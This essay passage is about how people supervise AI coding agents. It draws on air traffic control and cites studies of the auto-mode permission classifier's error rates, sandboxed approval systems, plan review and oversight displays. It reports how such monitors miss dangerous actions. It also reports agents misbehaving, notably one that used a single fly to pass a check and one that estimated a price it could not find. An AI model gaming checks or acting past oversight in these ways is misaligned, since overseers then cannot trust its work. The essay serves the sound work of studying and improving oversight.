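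Four air traffic controllers with almost 14 years' experience on average took part in the session, along with a pilot and a flight dispatcher, who plans and follows flights for an airline. They prepared with mock pages from future handbooks, then gathered around a static picture of a future radar screen. They could draw on it and discuss as many possibilities as they liked, with no hard time limit.

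In the incident, two streams of traffic were about to cross when one aircraft lost its radio. Its altitude reports and collision-avoidance equipment might have failed too. It had just reported starting to climb, so nobody knew its height. The participants disagreed about whether it would head for the nearest airport, hold in the air or continue to its home base.

One controller proposed taking direct control of all incoming aircraft and keeping them five miles apart. Others objected that this would be a "mad scramble" and might waste half the airspace. Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would have flooded the controllers with messages. Directing only the leading aircraft could have brought aircraft closer together, because the others would still have been choosing their own routes. A general warning to pilots was little use while nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. Eventually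 one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

The controllers had to decide when to intervene, how many aircraft to include and how much authority to take from each, and these choices depended on one another. If they intervened early, they had to include many aircraft because they did not yet know which ones were in danger. This led to a heavy workload, delays and resistance from pilots who saw no reason for the intervention. If they intervened late, they could focus on the few aircraft in danger, but had to give them detailed instructions with little time left, as the situation worsened.

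Dekker and Woods call this a double bind because early intervention is hard to justify and late intervention is hard to carry out. They argue that training cannot remove it, because time a supervisor spends gathering evidence leaves less time to act on it.

The study was small and used a static radar picture, so it could not measure how often controllers would have failed. It also had no comparison with ordinary air traffic control, where an aircraft without a radio is a difficult problem too. But the result is stronger in one respect because the participants could not agree on an intervention even with no time limit.

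### Too early or too late

Dekker and Woods argue that letting a computer decide when to call the person doesn't resolve the dilemma of when to involve them, because the designer still has to choose a threshold, and it will usually be too low or too high. If it is too low, the alarm sounds before there is any real problem, and if it is too high, the person takes over a situation that is already getting out of hand.

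The table shows this trade-off in auto mode's two stages, using Anthropic's published error rates from March 2026. The last row adds a calculation of how long an agent that acts every 10 seconds would take to accumulate 20 mistaken blocks, which is enough to bring back the prompts.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
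| Time until 20 mistaken blocks | About 40 minutes | About 14 hours |

The cautious first stage would interrupt the developer unnecessarily every 40 minutes. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that users frustrated by repeated false denials may disable such a guardrail or grant broader permissions. Adding the second stage makes unnecessary interruptions rare but lets more than twice as many dangerous actions through. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

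Requests with unclear limits are harder still. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the permitted target closely resembled forbidden ones, such as another person's computing job. The classifier allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it reviewed and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones. Many other unsafe actions were of a kind that auto mode does not send to the classifier. Including these, 81% of unsafe actions went ahead. Ji and colleagues stress that this result is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed the tasks to be difficult. Still, the classifier often made both kinds of error, and moving the threshold would have reduced one while increasing the other.

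Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. A classifier that reads only a command may not have enough information to predict its effects. A command to clean and rebuild a project might delete temporary files in one folder and the source code in another, depending on how the project defines "clean". *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system called Caper that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A separate AI model then reads a short report of what changed, and the system either keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

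They tested it on 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless task that used the same request and command. Without the report, the approving model blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report, those figures fell to 1% and 7.8%. The objection about thresholds therefore holds when the quality of evidence is fixed, but software can sometimes get better evidence by trying an action out, which a controller cannot do with an aircraft.

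With auto mode, harm still occurred in 62.7% of the same dangerous tasks. However, Wu, Chen and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the figure does not measure Anthropic's product.

### Blocking and undoing

Defenders of auto mode can point out that it avoids part of the double bind, because a blocked command, unlike an aircraft, can wait. The block also affects only that command, so nobody has to choose between restricting every agent and taking one over completely.

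This works for dangers that are visible in a single action. But an exception in Dekker and Woods's sense means that the agent is not coping, and auto mode's only automatic sign of this is a run of blocked actions. An agent that misunderstands its task and builds the wrong feature from permitted edits may never trigger one. The developer then faces a mild form of the controllers' dilemma, because interrupting after ten minutes means acting on a hunch, while waiting for the finished work may waste hours. At least pausing one agent early to ask a question takes only a minute or two and endangers nobody.

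The other reply, that people can undo mistakes afterwards, depends on someone noticing the mistakes. The experiment by Wu, Chen and colleagues suggests that this should not be the agent's job. They also tested YoloFS, a system that shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command so that it can reverse them. The agent reversed changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. Of the 36 in which it reversed nothing, 33 ended in harm. In total, 35.3% of the 102 tasks ended in harm, more than four times the rate when a separate model judged the changes before the system kept them.

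Nobody can undo an action whose effects have left the computer. On another set of 682 tasks, which included leaks of passwords and other data, the harm rate was 21.2% with YoloFS and 19.7% with no approval system. Caper reduced it to 6.7%, partly by cutting off the network while trying each command. Sending an email or making a payment eventually requires the network, so those actions still need a check beforehand.

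Delay also makes reversible actions harder to reverse. A developer can restore a changed file in seconds, but if the agent has spent three hours building on the change, restoring it may break everything that came later.

### What the person still knows

The engineer at Nuro once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left three sets of code changes for review. If the agent acted every 10 seconds, it would have taken 2,520 actions, and reviewing each for 30 seconds would take 21 hours, so he could only judge the results. Vorwerck reports that Nuro uses such runs for tasks with a measurable score, such as reducing a program's memory use. The engineer can use the score to check whether the agent made progress, but not whether it damaged something else.

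How much context a person needs depends on the decision. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its classifier had missed, it found that in most cases the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. The user can settle that without having watched the session, because a question like "Did you also mean the branches on the server?" takes seconds to answer. But to decide whether an agent should delete a database after a partly failed copy, a person who has been away for three hours has to reconstruct what happened earlier.

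Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel mills, where supervisors could see little of what the control system was doing. They often let problems grow because they did not know whether the automation was already correcting a fault or whether intervening would interfere. Operators working under management by exception in an aircraft simulation also overlooked vehicles that needed help, even though the software did more of the work.

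Auto mode may also encourage developers to answer hastily when it goes back to prompting them. A developer who returns to a paused session can restart it by approving one command. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, so most of these prompts are probably false alarms. Developers who learn this will expect the next prompt to be a false alarm too. Filtering out routine requests therefore reduces the number of prompts, but most of those that remain may still be harmless.

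People who are rarely called also get little practice, and Dekker and Woods doubt that experience would teach them when to step in. After a close call, controllers would tend to intervene earlier. When they intervene early, they can't find out whether they needed to, so they might gradually relax again until the next close call. A developer could go through the same cycle, returning to manual approval after an accident and giving it up after a quiet month.

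Unlike controllers, software teams can run a blocked or interrupted action in an isolated copy of the system to find out what it would have done. Reviewing a few of these cases each week would show developers which of their interventions were justified and let them practice on real examples without the pressure of a waiting agent.

Some engineers also keep manual review for work where mistakes would do the most harm. The Gusto engineer checks each action by hand when a session involves live infrastructure. The engineer at Nuro approves code reviews himself before colleagues see them, and a manager at the health technology company Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. This keeps them in practice on the decisions they care about most, but they have to recognise in advance which sessions will need manual review. An agent that starts with a routine task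 and reaches a production system two hours later will still be in auto mode unless someone has written a rule that restores manual approval.

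## Displays and workloads that keep the supervisor ahead

The third remedy is to redesign the work so that the supervisor knows in advance what the agent will do. A developer who has agreed to an eight-step plan can recognise step five when the agent reaches it, and notice when the agent does something else. By contrast, a permission prompt reaches people after the agent has chosen a command, and an automatic check may reach them after hours in which they saw nothing.

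The main argument for this is that supervisors can do their thinking when nothing is waiting. A developer may need ten minutes to understand a database migration. If they spend those minutes before the agent starts, they can answer its later requests in seconds. Otherwise, they need the same ten minutes when the agent asks to delete the old database, while other agents queue. All three explanations of failed supervision suggest this would help, because anticipation distinguishes strategic control, quicker decisions free capacity, and fewer requests leave less room for habit.

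Mitchell and colleagues add that supervision weakens the skills it depends on. People who oversee agents get less practice in the work itself and lose track of the task, so they are least prepared to step in when the agent fails. The researchers call on the companies that build agents to support people's attention and judgement, and on employers to provide training and breaks. Theirs is a position paper, and they did not test any of these proposals. Some of their evidence comes from activities other than supervising agents, such as writing essays with a chatbot.

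### One fly for the whole group

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the results fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

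In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls, and a supervisor can see at a glance if they don't. Passi and Singh recommend displays like this, which show the few signs that would reveal a failure in time to act on it. A full log is much harder to use. In one study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

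The plot can still look right when every label is off by one video frame. This can happen when an agent passes data between Python, which counts from 0, and MATLAB, which counts from 1.

These few cases come from one laboratory, where the scientists examined finished runs at their own pace. They show what an expert needs to see, but they don't establish how often an expert under time pressure would see it.

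### Plans before execution

If an agent lists its steps before it acts, a person can correct misunderstandings while that is still easy, and one decision covers many actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests they take this review seriously.

The weakness of approving plans is that the agent can carry out a good plan badly. In the fly task, the goal was right but the agent skipped a step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a later command. "Update the date library" reads the same whether the agent updates one library or all of them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do, so approving a plan may make people less watchful afterwards.

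A more detailed plan leaves less room for this but takes longer to write. The laboratory team debated how much of the method to include in its instructions. Short instructions left the agent to make its own assumptions, while full ones took the scientists more effort and risked solving the problem for the agent. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions but cost more to run with full ones. As a compromise, the supervisor could state conditions the result must meet, such as "every fly counts equally" or "both databases hold the same number of records", and leave the steps to the agent. Software could then check some of these conditions.

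Not everyone will do this work unprompted. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, found that all the developers saw a need to constrain agents, but some did more about it beforehand than others.

Agents also revise their plans when they meet an obstacle. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) suggests grouping an agent's actions under goals and sub-goals, and inviting the person to step in when the terms of the task change. A developer who had asked for corrected invoice dates would then learn that the agent now also plans to update every library, without having to infer this from a command.

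### Twelve people and a clearer display

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested displays for Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, in three studies. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once, using the agent's plan, screenshots and a log of its actions. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. The final result was still wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to compare aquarium tickets. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

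The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Participants who mistakenly approved an answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. People reviewing plans could make the same mistake.

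For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the log, so that clicking on a requirement showed its evidence. Passi and Singh recommend something very similar. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with each display, with a soft limit of five minutes per task. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table were calculated from the published averages.

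| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when detecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display did not help people catch more errors. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because nobody using the display rejected a correct answer. People who caught an error did so about 15% faster with the display, but the study was so small that this difference could be chance. People using the display were also more confident when they were wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect this was because the display put a green tick beside every requirement the agent reported meeting, even when the report was wrong.

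A reviewer who does 20 checks an hour and saves 41 seconds on each gains almost 14 minutes. The result therefore supports using better displays to make up for a shortage of capacity more than to correct poor judgement. It also applies only to detecting errors in finished work. The researchers prepared the checklists and highlights by hand, and a product that generated them automatically might do worse.

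### The missing amber border

In the Coventry experiment on monitoring fleets of vehicles, a border turned amber when a vehicle had stood still for ten seconds. Participants had learned that amber meant the stop was probably temporary. Bogg and Birrell withheld this alert at one vehicle's last stop in each session, and expected people to overlook more vehicles that needed help.

Without the alert, people intervened significantly more often, both at stops that needed no help (p = 0.002) and at stops designed to need it (p = 0.004). The alert therefore prevented unnecessary interventions, but it also discouraged people from intervening when they should have.

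Bogg and Birrell think that people feel an urge to act when something stands still, and that the alert relieves this urge by suggesting that the vehicle is handling the situation. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely people were to intervene (a correlation of 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary interventions occurred while passengers were getting in or out, when the display gave no progress updates.

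Each participant saw only four stops without the alert, always at the end of a session, so fatigue may have affected the results. People may also react differently when a signal they expect is missing than when the display never had one.

A message such as "working normally" could have the same two effects on a developer, discouraging them from interrupting a slow test and from checking on a stuck agent. Bogg and Birrell recommend showing a confirming message when the system is performing as expected and none when its confidence is low. This is hard to apply to an agent that has misunderstood its task, because its confidence may still be high. A measured fact, such as "this test has run for 20 minutes and usually takes 6", would leave the judgement to the developer.

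### Less help in dense traffic

Some displays help least when people are busiest. In *An evaluation of low-level automation navigation functions* (Aylward, Johannesson and colleagues, 2020), 16 vessel traffic operators, who advise ships from the shore, tried new tools in simulated traffic. The Baltic scenario had dense traffic, while the English Channel scenario left more time to plan. The table shows how often an observer saw the operators use each tool.

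| Tool | English Channel (lighter) | Baltic (dense) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a ship's planned route | 81 | 15 |
| Predicting where ships will meet | 18 | 11 |
| Warning when a ship leaves its route | 3 | 1 |
| Text messages | 99 | 48 |
| Sending a ship a suggested route | 65 | 45 |

Operators reviewed planned routes five times as often in the lighter traffic. Lundberg, Nylin and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling operator control work across traffic management domains*, conclude from this study that such automation makes work more proactive and can help when traffic density is low, but gives less support when time is short.

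Suggested routes worked better under time pressure. Operators in the Baltic scenario often used them to direct ships around an oil spill at short notice. A tool that carries out a decision quickly can save time in a rush, but operators need spare time to use one for thinking ahead.

The counts measure how much the operators used the tools, not safety. The operators were new to the tools, and the simulation delivered all 480 planned routes without the spacing of real traffic, so the operators could not sort through them. In real traffic, operators could review a route hours before the ship arrived.

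Lundberg and colleagues describe how Swedish train controllers plan ahead using a sheet that shows each train's planned journey as a line across time and distance. A controller can see where two trains will meet and change the plan before either driver gets there. A similar chart for coding agents could show that two of them are about to change the same file. The controllers mostly avoid using a function that sets several switches in a row, because it interferes with how far ahead they are thinking.

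### Support for each control mode

A tool could also change with the supervisor's situation. *Design of Multi-mode Support Systems for Airline Operations* (Feigh and Pritchett) proposes different support for three of Hollnagel's control modes. The last column applies these proposals to coding agents.

| Mode | For an airline manager | For a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Compares many solutions on several measures | Compares two plans and their later consequences |
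| Tactical | Supports the procedure, warns when it no longer applies and double-checks the result | Runs the release checklist and flags conditions it does not cover |
| Opportunistic | Highlights the flight in most trouble, with one click to delay or cancel it | Highlights the most dangerous request, with one click to refuse it or pause the agent |

They regard opportunistic control as the lowest mode in which a support system can help. But a developer in scrambled control might still benefit from a button that pauses every agent.

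Support should be simpler under time pressure because a careful method can fail if there is no time to finish it. Feigh and Pritchett (2006), in *Design of Support Systems for Dynamic Decision Making in Airline Operations*, cite research in which the effect of time pressure depended on whether people chose a strategy that suited the situation. Simple rules can be more accurate than an elaborate method when time is limited.

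It is hard to know when to switch displays. Feigh and Pritchett found no observable sign of a person's mode, so they let users choose the display and planned a test with airline managers. But someone who is choosing almost at random may not think to change it. Software could switch the display when the queue reaches a certain length, but a screen that rearranges itself in an emergency might waste more time than it saves.

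Niwa and Hollnagel proposed in 2001 that alarm displays should adapt to the operator. In quiet periods, such a display might list every alarm chronologically. During a flood of alarms, it might group them by probable cause, so that 20 failures from one broken test server appear as a single item. If the software guesses the cause wrongly, it will hide an unrelated fault in the group. Stanton and colleagues found that people missed more messages when the messages came faster. They favoured defining and presenting alarms better over blocking those that had already gone off.

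### Grouping by consequence

Supervisors do not need to review every reversible action immediately. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests that low-risk steps may need only a log and a later check, while high-impact steps generally need a preview or approval. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an intermediate arrangement in which the agent acts but a person inspects the results before the system commits them. The system can therefore let an action run, group it with others for later review, or hold it.

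Checking every item individually seems to suit people badly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses. The study recorded their experience but not how many errors they caught. Salerno and colleagues found that 30.8% of the developers they surveyed review an agent's changes step by step.

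Grouping changes for review reduces interruptions and shows how the changes fit together. Two participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted the agent to ask its questions all at once. In Turan's model, escalating some actions was safer than escalating all of them, which is another reason to limit the number of reviews.

When a supervisor reviews changes in groups, the agent may build on a mistake before anyone sees it, and the supervisor can miss the one change that matters in a large group. "50 files changed" is a poor summary if 49 files contain new date formats and one contains a new price. A useful display would list the price change first.

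### Limits, relief and practice

A cap on parallel agents keeps the reviewer from falling behind, but less work gets done. Research does not yet show where to set the cap, a gap that *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* stresses for people who supervise many agents at once. A team could find its own limit by planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, in an agent's output. The team would add one agent at a time and stop when reviewers began to miss more of the errors. The same paper warns that employers could misuse records of missed errors to judge staff, and that people may start working to improve their scores.

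Extra reviewers help during a surge only if the surge lasts longer than they need to catch up. If twelve requests take three minutes each, one developer would need 36 minutes to review them. If a colleague joins at once but needs six minutes to understand the tasks, the two finish in 21 minutes. With only four requests, the colleague's help shortens the work from 12 minutes to 9. Aylward and colleagues suggest dividing the work differently in ports with constant dense traffic, with a second operator reviewing the planned routes.

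Mitchell and colleagues also propose enforced breaks, shifts, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. These may help a tired reviewer, but each handover loses some context, and half a day of practice a week takes up a tenth of a developer's time. Passi and Singh argue that employers should treat oversight as part of the job, with its own time, training and authority to stop an agent, rather than add it informally to a full workload.

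### More agents for each person

The main objection to all this is that an employer may use any time saved to give each developer more agents. In the earlier fan-out example, each agent worked for 9 minutes and then needed 1 minute of attention, so a developer who was busy 70% of the time could run seven. If a better display cuts that minute to 45 seconds, the same seven agents take up 54% of the developer's time. But the developer could then run nine agents and be about as busy as before.

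More agents also mean more errors to miss. If each agent makes one serious error a day and the developer catches 13 out of 24, as in the display experiment, the developer would miss about three errors a day with seven agents and about four with nine.

The worry is realistic. Aylward and colleagues themselves mention that automated monitoring could greatly expand the area that a vessel traffic centre covers.

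Nine agents may make more errors only because they complete more work, with the number of errors per task unchanged. That is acceptable for mistakes that are easy to repair, but not for a deleted database. Employers can also base staffing on evidence. According to Aylward and colleagues, the decision to remove the flight engineer from airliner cockpits followed a full year of observations and a detailed workload analysis. Mitchell and colleagues would also drop targets for output volume and separate the reviewer's role from that of anyone who benefits from an approval.

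These replies work where someone has the authority to refuse to add another agent. They are weaker for developers who choose how many agents they run, because those developers gain from the extra output and see idle time as waste.

### One developer with five agents

This design combines several of these measures for a developer at an online shop who supervises five agents. The times are illustrative. Before each agent starts, the developer spends three minutes on its plan, which states the goal, the conditions the result must meet and any irreversible step. The agents start one after another, so this takes 15 minutes.

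| Agent's task | Runs | Grouped for review | Waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the dates on invoices | Edits and tests in its own copy of the code | Changed files, with sample invoices before and after | Release to customers |
| Write new tests | Writing and running tests in its own copy | New tests, with any change to an old test listed first | Nothing |
| Move customer records | Copying and counting records | Differences between the two databases | Deletion of the old database |
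| Update software libraries | Trial updates in an isolated copy | Updated libraries and failed tests | Installation on the live site |
| Announce a price change | Reading the price list and writing drafts | All versions of the email together | Sending the email |

The five agents each take one action every 10 seconds, or 1,800 actions an hour in total. The developer reviews each agent's grouped work every half hour. Each review takes 2 minutes, so reviews take 20 minutes an hour. Three waiting requests take 3 minutes each, and four changes of plan take 1 minute each. That adds up to 33 minutes, or 55% of the hour. An agent stops when two groups of its work are waiting for review, which limits how much unchecked work can build up.

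When the third agent asks to delete the old database, the display shows the plan's condition that both databases must hold the same number of records. Beside it is a count from separate software, which is 40 records short, so the developer refuses. The display helps only because the developer thought of that condition during the plan review. If a monthly report still depends on the old database and nobody listed that dependency, the display gives no warning.

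Later the test server breaks down and stops four agents. The developer sees one item, "test server not responding", and spends 3 minutes on it instead of 12. If more than 15 minutes of requests are waiting, the display hides the grouped work, starts the list with the request where delay would do the most harm, and shows one button to pause every agent and another to call a colleague.

A sixth agent, at the same rate, would raise the developer's workload to 66%, still under the usual threshold of 70%. Two extra waiting requests in an hour would then raise it to 76%, compared with 65% for five agents. The sixth agent would also take up some of the 27 free minutes, leaving the developer less time to ask whether all the tasks are still worth doing.
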